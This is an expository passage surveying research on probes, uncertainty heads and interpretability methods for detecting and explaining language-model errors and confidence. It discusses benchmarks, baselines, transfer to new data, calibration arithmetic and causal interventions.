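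Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Confidence*, replaced the process reward model with an "uncertainty head", a small network attached to the model doing the reasoning. For each token, the head receives the attention weights on the previous one to three tokens and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. It passes these through a few transformer layers, averages the result over the step, and classifies the step as correct or not. The head has fewer than 10 million parameters, while the process reward models in the comparison have 1.5 to 8 billion. Unlike the probes above, it doesn't use the activation vectors themselves.

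The training data consisted of about 32,000 of the model's own solutions to mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning model, given the reference answer, judged whether each step was correct. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the test data, and its labels agreed with human judgements on 87% to 99% of steps, depending on the dataset.

Wrong steps are rare in some datasets, so the researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged steps that are wrong, averaged as more steps are flagged. Flagging steps at random would score the share of all steps that are wrong, which was 0.06 on GSM8K and 0.59 on a set of meeting-planning problems. The last column of the table is from a different test, where the model wrote five or ten solutions to each problem and each method picked one. The heads and reward models picked the solution whose worst step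 scored highest. All the results are for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Wrong steps, mathematics | Wrong steps, planning and general questions | Accuracy when picking a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 0.129 | 0.368 | 59.8% |
| Probability of the text | 0.174 | 0.418 | 62.7% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.182 | 0.409 | – |
| Skywork reward model, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.281 | 0.426 | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math reward model, 7 billion parameters | 0.514 | 0.595 | 61.5% |
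| Uncertainty head, labels from Qwen3-8B | 0.461 | 0.618 | 62.3% |
| Uncertainty head, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.441 | 0.617 | 62.8% |

The heads found wrong steps almost as well as the best reward model on mathematics and slightly better on other material, although they were trained only on mathematics. The large reward models were also trained on mathematics, with far more data, and may have specialised in it. Heads trained on labels from Qwen3-8B did as well as those trained on labels from DeepSeek-R1, so a stronger judge doesn't seem to be necessary. Both versions clearly beat every method based on output probabilities alone.

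That advantage almost disappeared when the task was to pick a solution. Choosing the most probable text gave 62.7%, about the same as the best head, and choosing the solution with the fewest steps gave 61.9%, better than any of the reward models. Some of the narrowing comes from one set of trip-planning problems, where both simple rules did unusually well. But the results also show that better detection of wrong steps need not lead to many more right answers. A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, as Goel and colleagues found with planted errors.

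The heads and reward models probably detect somewhat different errors, because the heads use the model's internal signals while reward models take the text as input. A classifier that combined Ni and colleagues' head with a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.613 on one mathematics set, compared with 0.586 for the reward model alone and 0.529 for the head alone.

### How much waiting for the answer helps

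A model's confidence before it answers can be compared with its confidence afterwards. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) does this with two prompts. The first shows the model a problem and asks it to estimate, without attempting a solution, how likely it is to solve it, from 0 to 100%. The second shows it the problem and its own answer and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, used the same design and added probes that read the activations at the end of each prompt.

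The questions covered factual recall, logic and mathematics. Stated confidence was usually better when given after the answer than before it, most clearly in mathematics. On the mathematics questions, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.61 to 0.77, and their expected calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.21. For five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.62. On the logic questions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher AUROC before answering than after.

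Kale could train probes only on the open models. The AUROC of these probes also rose once the answer was available.

| Questions | Probe before the answer | Distilled predictor, before the answer | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Reading confidence after the answer rather than before it gave a moderate improvement, between 0.03 and 0.09, but took 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation. The probes outperformed stated confidence at both points, by 0.05 to 0.15 in AUROC. Kale gives no text-only baseline, so some of that advantage may come from recognising hard questions.

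The middle column is an attempt to get some of the benefit without the wait. Kale first trained a probe on activations from after the answer. A second predictor then learned to reproduce that probe's scores from activations before the answer, by minimising

Σ (prediction − score of the later probe)²

over the training questions. In use, only the second predictor runs, so the model doesn't have to answer first. Going by the averages in the table, it closed between half and three quarters of the gap.

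The predictor can use only information present in the earlier activations, but the later probe's scores give it a better training signal than ordinary labels. An ordinary label records only whether an answer was right or wrong, while the later probe might give 0.9 to one right answer and 0.55 to a lucky one. These graded scores are easier to learn from when there are few examples. Kale reports that 25 examples were enough for the distilled predictor to beat an ordinary probe trained on the same number. However, the later probe had already been trained on the full set of labelled answers, so the method still requires those labels, though it saves computation when the system is in use. The predictors transferred to other datasets of the same kind but did much worse across kinds, such as from factual recall to mathematics.

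## Testing the probe on new data and against shortcuts

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out questions from the benchmark used to train it. These have the same format, mix of topics, and kinds of grading errors as the training questions, and about the same share of wrong answers. A probe that learned any of these will still score well, but a deployed system may face questions that differ in all of them.

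An accuracy score can also mislead without a baseline. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, using activations from its start. On trivia, the classifiers were 76% accurate for LLaMA 3 8B and 78% for Qwen 2.5 7B. But always predicting "right" would have been 70% accurate for LLaMA and 57% for Qwen, so the classifiers beat that baseline by 6 points for LLaMA and about 22 for Qwen. LLaMA's own rating of its answers did better than the classifier, at 79%.

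### Moving to another benchmark

Srey and colleagues sorted their seven datasets by format into short answers, yes-no questions and multiple choice. They trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. The table gives the average AUROC for Qwen3-8B.

| Feature | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Mean activations | 0.797 | 0.640 |
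| Last-token activations | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Recent attention | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Top ten probabilities | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Entropy | 0.389 | 0.421 |

The strongest features performed almost as well on a different set of short-answer questions. Changing the format reduced performance much more. The lookback ratio fell close to chance, but internal variance performed about as well as before.

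The likely reason is that internal variance leaves the probe little room to learn anything specific to a dataset. It consists of only three numbers. One of its two measures of disagreement between layers is

1 − ‖average of the layers' vectors, each scaled to length 1‖

The measure is 0 if every layer's vector points the same way. For two unit vectors at right angles, the average has a length of 0.71, so the measure is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. It's hard to tell from such a number whether a question was about sport or its answer was "yes". A raw vector with thousands of numbers contains both facts, and a probe can use them if they happen to predict errors in the training set. Probes with more layers of their own, which can learn more complicated cues, generally transferred worse than linear ones.

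Compression alone doesn't make a feature reliable. Entropy is a single number, but its AUROC was below 0.5 on new datasets because the probe often learned the wrong direction. The ranking of features also changed considerably when Srey and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma 3 12B, although raw activations and attention again lost most of their advantage. It makes sense to test how a feature transfers on the model it will be used with.

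### From short answers to long texts

Srey and colleagues also trained probes on about 7,000 short answers from all seven benchmarks and applied them to long texts about people, artworks, books, cities and other subjects. One language model split each text into single factual claims, and another marked each claim as true or false. The table gives the average AUROC over eight sets of texts.

| Score | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
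|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on internal variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Probe on lookback ratio | 0.614 | 0.486 | 0.622 |
| Probe on last-token activations | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Entropy, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

The best of these three probes did no better than plain entropy, which needs no labels. Both take less compute than semantic entropy. Performance also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. For Qwen3-8B, the internal-variance probe had an AUROC of 0.78 on films and 0.59 on events.

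Training on long texts didn't solve the problem. A last-token probe trained on 256 claims from Qwen3-8B's biographies reached 0.782 on biographies from the same source, but averaged 0.620 on the other eight sets. Some of that drop may come from the labels, because the model that labeled the claims had reference documents for the original biographies but not for the other texts.

### One signal or many

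If a model had a single internal measure of uncertainty, probes trained on different datasets should have similar directions and work on each other's data. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) tested this in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* with 16 datasets covering facts, common sense, school science, lists, mathematics and code. They trained a separate linear probe for each dataset and layer to predict whether the model's answer was right.

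Most of the probes beat chance on their own dataset but scored close to chance on the others. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all pairs of probe directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity close to zero. The main exceptions were between datasets on the same subject. Probes trained on one set of math word problems often worked on the other two, and sets of factual questions also shared some signal. This fits *No Answer Needed*, where a direction learned from trivia worked on several kinds of factual question but failed on math word problems.

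The low cosine similarities are weaker evidence against a shared signal than they look. Suppose each probe's direction is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a dataset-specific part of length 3, and all these parts are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between two probes' directions is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1, even though both contain the shared signal. With thousands of weights and limited training data, random noise in the weights would lower the similarity further.

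The poor transfer is better evidence for separate signals, but some of the near-chance results could come from a misplaced threshold between "right" and "wrong". Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends on that threshold as well as on the ranking.

Probes can transfer much better when only the language changes. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen3 8B's answers to French questions, then applied it, without retraining, to answers in five other languages. The questions in all six languages were translations of the same set. For comparison, they also trained a separate probe on each of the other languages.

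| Language | AUROC of the French probe | AUROC of a probe trained on that language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The probe trained on French worked as well in Spanish and Russian as probes trained on those languages. In Japanese it missed most of the available signal, though on a second set of questions its AUROC was 0.72 in Japanese, compared with 0.78 in French.

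The two studies are compatible. Translation changes the words but keeps the topics, the format and the facts the model has to recall. A model could have one uncertainty signal for factual recall, largely independent of language, and another for arithmetic. Even with translated questions, the probe could be recognising hard topics, since those are the same in every language. It is safer to train on the kinds of task the system will face than to assume a single "uncertainty direction" covers them all.

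### Ruling out the wording of the question

A probe may predict errors from a question's topic, difficulty or length. The most direct check is to measure how much the probe adds to a classifier that uses only the text.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with the strongest of four baselines, which used the question's words, simple measures of its text, its subject area and its expected difficulty. The 784 questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Many test sets contain only easy old questions and new ones, so a classifier can predict errors by detecting "2025" in the question. The obscure questions, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, make this shortcut less reliable because the models often get them wrong even though the answers were probably in their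 training data.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's accuracy at predicting which answers were right was only 2.4 points above the best baseline overall, and 2.5 points below it on the obscure questions alone. Neither difference was larger than the variation between test splits. Knowing the type of question already helps a lot with this prediction, because the model got 62% of the well-known questions right, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those about later events.

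On a sample of PopQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the text baselines by 25 points, compared with 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for the larger Qwen3-4B. When Kazei trained the Llama probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. One possible explanation is that Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions it had answered wrongly in tests. The published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe nothing similar, but Kazei didn't test this explanation directly.

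The 25-point gap might shrink with a better text classifier. Kazei's baselines used word counts and a few hand-made features. They didn't include the kind of text embedding that beat most of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes on trivia.

Test questions with misleading wording make the comparison stricter. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such questions to test probes that predict which capability a request calls for. The probes were right 79% of the time, against about 62% for classifiers based on short word sequences or sentence embeddings. This shows that a probe can outperform text-based classifiers even when the wording is misleading, but these probes didn't predict uncertainty. A similar test for uncertainty could use easy questions on topics where the model usually fails, and hard ones on topics where it usually succeeds.

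### Length, other models and shuffled labels

Answer length is an especially simple shortcut. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that false answers tend to be longer than true ones, and that using length alone to detect them often works as well as more sophisticated methods. Comparing right and wrong answers of similar length avoids this problem.

*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, a benchmark that Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues posted on a forum in 2026, used this kind of matching for chains of thought. One task was to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. A long chain is more likely to be near its end, so the team balanced the two outcomes within each 500-token range of length. They also balanced the outcomes for each question, so that recognising the question wouldn't help.

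Probes trained on chemistry, ethical dilemmas and other non-mathematical material still had an AUROC above 0.9 on mathematical puzzles. GPT-5.2, which read the text and gave a confidence score, reached only about 0.6 even in the easier version of the test. But a classifier based on word frequencies also beat GPT-5.2 easily, so GPT-5.2's low score doesn't show that the text lacks the information. The test set also had only 58 examples.

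A text baseline must receive all the text that could have influenced the activations. If it receives only the second half of a chain of thought, the probe has an unfair advantage, because activations in the second half contain information about the first half.

Another control is to run the same text through a different model and train the probe on that model's activations. If the probe works equally well, it probably isn't detecting anything private to the model that wrote the text. Srey and colleagues tried this on claims from long texts. For claims written by Qwen3-8B, the internal-variance probe averaged 0.681 with Qwen3-8B's own activations and 0.687 with those of the smaller Qwen3-4B. For claims written by Gemma 3 12B, it averaged 0.591 with Gemma's own activations and 0.629 with Qwen3-4B's.

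This means customers of closed models could run the text through an open model and probe that instead. It also weakens the case that these probes detect self-knowledge in the model that wrote the text, since the second model may simply assign lower probability to false claims. Not every combination worked. When Srey and colleagues used Gemma to read Qwen3-8B's claims, the lookback-ratio probe scored 0.44, worse than guessing.

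A shuffled-label test measures how much of a probe's advantage could come from chance or from selecting the best layer. Researchers assign the "right" and "wrong" labels at random and repeat the entire procedure, including the choice of layer. In Kazei's comparison, the probe got the best of 29 layers while the baseline got the best of only four classifiers, so we would expect a small positive margin even if the activations added nothing. A shuffled-label test showed that margins of about 1 point shouldn't count as evidence. But shuffling also removes any link between errors and topics, so a probe that relies entirely on the topic will still pass the test.

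### Hard tasks on chains of thought

The other tasks from Ivanova and colleagues show how differently a probe can fail on new material. In most of them, a classifier has to sort chains of thought into two classes, and the score is

share of positives it detects × share of negatives it correctly rejects

Guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

In one task, a probe must detect whether a model agreed with a user because of the user's stated opinion. A linear probe scored 0.81 on moral dilemmas like those in its training data but fell to about chance on questions about whether comments were sarcastic. Its AUROC fell less, so much of the failure came from a threshold that didn't suit the new data. The task also had a shortcut, because models tend to follow a suggestion when they are unsure. A baseline that used only the uncertainty of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.83, so a probe that seems to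 detect this kind of agreement may be detecting uncertainty instead.

Another task is to tell whether a given chain of thought reached the model's usual answer to a question or a rare one. Each question contributes equal numbers of both, so a probe can't succeed by recognising hard questions. Most methods barely beat chance on new material. Most of the questions were moral dilemmas with no correct answer, so the result is little evidence about factual errors, but it shows how much accuracy can drop when probes can't rely on differences between questions.

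The most relevant task is to predict the entropy of a model's answer partway through its reasoning. Here the score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. An attention probe scored 0.42 on familiar questions, but its median over four new datasets was −0.88.

A probe can have a negative R² and still pick up the signal. Suppose the true entropies have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the probe's predictions are all exactly 0.2 too high. They rank every case correctly, but R² is 1 − 0.04 ÷ 0.01, or −3. Ivanova and colleagues think something like this is plausible, because the average entropy was about 0.03 on one of the new datasets and 0.45 on another. A rank correlation would be a better test of whether the signal survived.

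### Recall or truth

Even a probe that passes these controls may detect something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it associates with the subject. For example, a model can falsely answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it associates him strongly with the city. In their view, the model produces this error in much the same way as a correct fact. A different process occurs when the model has learned nothing about a person and just names a plausible city, and a probe can detect the difference.

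To test this, they gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed the error as "associated" with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise.

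| Score, LLaMA-3-8B | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on last-token activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes were much worse at separating associated errors from correct answers. Adding associated errors to the training set also lowered a probe's AUROC for detecting unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

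Detecting failed recall is still useful, even if it isn't the same as detecting falsehood. Of LLaMA's 8,787 errors, 84% were unassociated, the kind that the probe detects well. The probe's weaker results on associated errors also follow partly from the definition, since Cheang and colleagues chose those errors because they resemble recall. The last-token probe's score of 0.69 is clearly above the scores for answer probability and popularity, so the activations it reads contain information that those measures miss.

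That last point is weakened by the fact that every associated error depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, so a probe could get part of its 0.69 just by detecting unusually strong dependence. The share of errors that are easy to detect also falls for well-known subjects. Associated errors made up about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects but 29% on the most popular, which people presumably ask about more often.

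For short factual completions, the evidence supports the claim that activations mainly reflect recall rather than truth. This fits the results of Tan and colleagues, whose probe did worse on errors that a model repeats every time. The evidence doesn't show that activations contain no information about truth, and the experiments didn't cover reasoning or long answers. A high probe score is therefore stronger evidence that the model recalled something than that the recalled information is true.

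### When the error rate changes

A probe can rank answers equally well on new data and still become much less useful, because its alarms depend on how common errors are. Suppose a probe catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of right ones. Here is what happens with 1,000 answers:

| | 30% of answers wrong | 2% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 240 of 300 | 16 of 20 |
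| Right answers flagged | 70 of 700 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 240 ÷ 310 = 77% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |

In general, if e is the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of errors caught and f the share of right answers flagged, the share of correct flags is

c·e ÷ (c·e + f·(1 − e))

The AUROC doesn't depend on e, so it can't be used to detect the change. Differences this large occurred in the long texts that Srey and colleagues tested, where the share of true claims ranged from 33% in one set of Qwen3-8B's biographies to 95% in Gemma's texts about books. Differences in how the claims were marked may explain part of that range.

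The probe's probabilities also need correcting. If right and wrong answers produce the same scores as before and only their proportions have changed, the correction works as it does after class balancing. One multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

new ratio of right to wrong answers ÷ old ratio

In the example, the ratio rises from 70:30 (2.33) to 98:2 (49), a factor of 21. A probe output of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43 that the answer is right. Multiplying by 21 gives corrected odds of 9, or a probability of 90%. An operator who kept the old threshold would have flagged this answer even though it was very likely right.

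People usually estimate the new error rate by checking a random sample of answers. With 300 answers and a true error rate of 2%, they would expect to find six errors, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large change but allows only a rough correction.

The simple correction fails if the scores themselves have shifted, as they may with a new format or language. Kyriakou and colleagues found that ranking transferred best between related languages, while calibration depended more on how similar the model's accuracy was in the two languages. Recalibrating the probe on labelled answers from the new setting can correct both kinds of change. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest temperature scaling, which divides the probe's raw score by a constant, or isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Isotonic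 regression is more flexible but needs more data.

Temperature scaling is a poor choice when the error rate has changed, because it leaves a probability of 50% at 50% whatever constant one uses. Multiplying the odds by 21 would turn that 50% into 95%. Platt scaling can make this correction because it also adds a constant to the score.

Recalibrating the probe does not make it better at finding errors. When only 2% of answers are wrong, 77% of the flags would be correct only if the probe still caught 80% of errors while flagging about 0.5% of right answers instead of 10%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the probe would also miss more errors.

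### A checklist for published claims

1. **Simple baselines.** Does the probe beat always guessing the more common outcome, the entropy of the model's output and the model's own stated confidence?
2. **Text alone.** Did a strong classifier see the same text as the model, and how much did the probe add?
3. **New material.** Did the researchers change the format and the type of task, or only the questions? Did they choose the layer and threshold before seeing the new data?
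4. **Matched comparisons.** Does the result hold among answers of similar length and questions of similar difficulty, or between different answers to the same question?
5. **Chance and selection.** Is the gain larger than the one that shuffled labels produce when the researchers repeat the search over layers?
6. **Whose knowledge.** If the claim is that a model knows its own limits, do its activations predict its errors better than another model's do?
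7. **Confident errors.** Is there a separate score for wrong answers that the model repeats or associates strongly with the subject?
8. **Expected use.** What share of flags would be correct at the error rate of the intended system, and are the probabilities calibrated there?

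## Finding what in the network carries the signal

A probe can succeed by reading information that the model never uses. Suppose the later layers of a network compute an answer from a weighted sum of the activations, u·h, while a probe predicts errors from a different weighted sum, w·h. The two sums may rise and fall together because both depend on how familiar the question is. But adding αw to the activations changes the later layers' sum by

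α(u·w)

which is zero if the two directions are at right angles. In this simplified case the probe predicts errors, yet changing the activations along its direction does nothing to the answer. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output.

### Tools for changing activations

Ablation replaces the output of one component with zeros or with an average over many inputs. If the model's behaviour changes, the component was necessary for it. Activation patching, also called causal tracing, tests whether a component is sufficient. The researcher saves the activations from a normal run, then runs the model again with part of the prompt blanked out, and copies one saved vector into the damaged run. The share of the original behaviour that returns is

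(restored − damaged) ÷ (normal − damaged)

If the probability of the right answer is 0.9 normally, 0.1 after the damage and 0.5 once the vector is restored, then restoring the vector has recovered half of the lost probability. Removal and restoration tests can both miss parts of the network that carry the signal. When two places carry the same information, removing only one may have no effect, and when the model needs several vectors together, restoring only one may not help.

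Steering adds a vector along a chosen direction, but one direction can mix several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features, drawn from a list of many thousands. Ideally, each feature has a single meaning. The autoencoders that Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used for Llama-3.1-8B turn 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, most of them zero at any one time. Training penalises active features and minimises

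‖x − x̂‖²

where x is the original vector and x̂ is the version rebuilt from the features. To suppress a feature, one sets it to zero, rebuilds the vector, and adds the resulting difference to the original activations. Information that the autoencoder failed to capture then stays in place.

### Recalling an answer and recognising a name

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the parts of a network that retrieve an answer also produce the signal that a P(IK) probe reads. Their linear probe read the last layer's activations at the end of the question. They intervened on eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and compared the effects on the answer and on the probe.

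In the patching experiment, researchers asked questions such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", blanked out the name and restored one vector at a time. They predicted that restoring a vector would bring the probe's output and the probability of the right answer back toward normal by the same proportion. If the probe's output rose from 0.2 to 0.5, halfway back to its normal 0.8, the probability of the right answer should also come halfway back. In most cases, this rule explained over 60% of the variation in that probability.

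Ablating one layer at a time gave a looser match, explaining a median of 33% of the variation. The match was still better than for randomly shuffled layers in 36 of 38 model-dataset combinations. Removing random groups of components gave a similar result, and the same components tended to matter for both accuracy and the probe.

This is good evidence that recall and the P(IK) signal depend on the same parts of the network, at least for factual questions, but weaker evidence that they are the same computation. The probe reads the last layer of the network that produces the answer, so damage to earlier layers can easily affect both recall and the signal, and some layers matter for nearly everything the model writes. The patching test also left out questions where the model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less, which is where confident errors occur.

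The two effects sometimes differed. For a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's output but lowered the probability of the answer "Google" below its level in the damaged run. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the model may have circuitry that stops it from copying words from the question.

A more specific mechanism depends on whether the model recognises the subject of a question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 models to find features that respond to names the model recognises and others that respond to names it doesn't. Steering with these features could induce or suppress hallucinations, so the model uses them.

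Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but features for familiar names suppress that refusal. The name Michael Jordan activates those features, so the model answers, while the invented name Michael Batkin doesn't, so the model declines. The model can give a confident wrong answer when it recognises a name but lacks the requested fact, because recognising the name suppresses the refusal and the model guesses.

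This account fits two earlier results. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe gave its lowest scores to questions that the model declined to answer. Cheang and colleagues' probes had the most trouble detecting errors that the model associated strongly with the subject, and these errors were more common for well-known subjects.

### Separating uncertainty from error, and one kind of uncertainty from another

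Patel and colleagues used cases where a model is unsure but right, or sure but wrong, to ask whether different features track uncertainty and error. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B about 7,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured the entropy over the four options. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain.

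They looked for two kinds of difference. A feature that is more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers tracks uncertainty, because correctness is the same in both groups. A feature that is more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones tracks error. Some features passed both tests. The researchers then suppressed features of each type, with these results for Llama:

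| Feature type | Number found | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | One feature in the last layer lowered accuracy by 10.2 points |
| Error only | 255 | Almost no change in accuracy for 68% of the 137 features tested |
| Both | 102 | Suppressing 55 selected features together raised accuracy by 1.1 points and cut entropy by 75% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the model has features that track its errors but do nothing. Chance is a simpler explanation for at least some of them. The study tested thousands of features at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so some would pass even if they didn't track errors, and suppressing those would have no effect. Classifiers that used the error-only features were also close to chance on new questions. When the researchers divided questions at the median entropy instead of using the outer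 quarters, only 7.5% of these features stayed in the error-only category, and most of the rest moved into the mixed one.

The result for the mixed features is better supported, because suppressing an equal number of random features, chosen by the same screening rule, changed almost nothing. But suppressing the mixed features raised accuracy only from 61.9% to 63.0%, while entropy fell from 0.82 to 0.21. It mostly made the model more certain of answers it would have given anyway, which probably made its probabilities less reliable.

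Three of the 102 mixed features, all from one middle layer, predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.787. Using them to decide which questions to decline raised the model's accuracy from 62% on all questions to 81% on the 53% it still answered, entirely by leaving out doubtful answers. The entropy of the model's output predicted correctness slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805, so the three features are more useful as a clue to where the signal forms than for improving detection.

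Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tried to separate the causes of uncertainty at every token without using labelled answers. They chose words that express ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence or general doubt, and matching words that express certainty. For each word, they estimated which direction in a middle layer makes the model more likely to write it, working backwards from the model's output weights with an average of how changes in the middle layer affect the last one. For each category, they subtracted the average direction for the certain words from the average for the uncertain words to get an axis. They then adjusted the four axes to be at right angles to each other.

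The score of a token on category c is

ln(1 + e^(2a_c))

where the four values of a are the token's alignments with the axes, rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. A token that aligns with one axis and is neutral on the other three scores 2.13 on that category and 0.69 on each of the rest, so about 51% of its total belongs to the first. The rescaling discards the overall strength of the alignment. These shares therefore describe the mix of uncertainty at a token, but not how much there is.

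In one example, Qwen3.5 answered a question about whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. The readout showed uncertainty mostly from missing information where the model wrote that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness. It changed to uncertainty from conflicting evidence where the model contrasted Hamlet's love for Ophelia with his cruelty to her.

Braun and colleagues predicted errors by combining the four scores at the token that ends the reasoning and multiplying the result by the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, this product had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.69 for output length alone. Among outputs of similar length, the AUROC was 0.69 for the product, 0.66 for entropy alone and 0.52 for length. Using the internal signal as well as entropy therefore improved prediction slightly.

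Adding one category's direction to the activations made models hesitate even on simple questions. This shows that the directions can influence the output, but such an effect is expected because they were built from words for doubt. The benchmarks also test only whether the combined score predicts errors, not whether "ambiguity" or "missing information" correctly explains a particular case.

### A confidence signal stored just after the answer

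Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined whether a model works out its confidence only when asked to rate it, or does so automatically after each answer and retrieves the result later. Their prompts contained a question, the model's answer, a newline and then the request for a rating. Because the newline comes before the request, any confidence signal there must have formed without the request.

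They found such a signal in Gemma 3 27B. Steering the activations at the newline raised or lowered the model's confidence rating, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token immediately after the newline had no effect, although a probe could read confidence there too.

The researchers copied newline activations from one question to another to test whether the newline stored only the content of the answer, from which later layers could compute a rating. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the low-confidence question's rating. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused much smaller changes, so the effect didn't come only from the disruption of inserting another question's activations.

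They then traced the route by blocking attention between tokens. In a short version of the prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the newline changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer in earlier layers changed about 20%. The information seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the rating. In a longer prompt, blocking the direct link between the newline and the colon had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the many tokens between them.

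The stored signal contains more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the newline's activations explained 38%. The interventions had only partial effects, though, so this is probably one of several ways the model produces a rating.

The same position also helps the model recognise its mistakes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. It approved 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Blanking out the answer lowered a measure of error detection, for which zero means no ability to tell right from wrong, from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline's activations at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89, a recovery of

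(0.89 − 0.09) ÷ (1.17 − 0.09) = 74%

Restoring the next token's activations recovered nothing. Removing the newline's activations from an otherwise normal run had an effect only when the researchers also removed those of the answer's last token. The newline is sufficient for much of the model's error detection but not necessary, because the answer's last token carries a copy of the signal.

When Gemma could revise its answers, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether anything predicted which new answers would be right for 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed. The model's stated confidence and output probabilities didn't, but a probe at the newline did slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61. The AUROC was 0.77 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

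The error-detection probe's direction was almost at right angles to a P(IK) probe's, with a cosine similarity of 0.007. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's check on an answer is separate from its knowledge of the subject. This need not contradict Teplica and colleagues, who compared which components matter, because the same layers can write two signals in different directions. A low cosine similarity is also weak evidence of separation, as it was for the probes trained on different datasets.

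Other experiments link confidence to behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma from low to high confidence, which reduced how often it declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%. They defined confidence partly by comparison with the option to abstain, so the steering direction may include some preference for or against abstaining.

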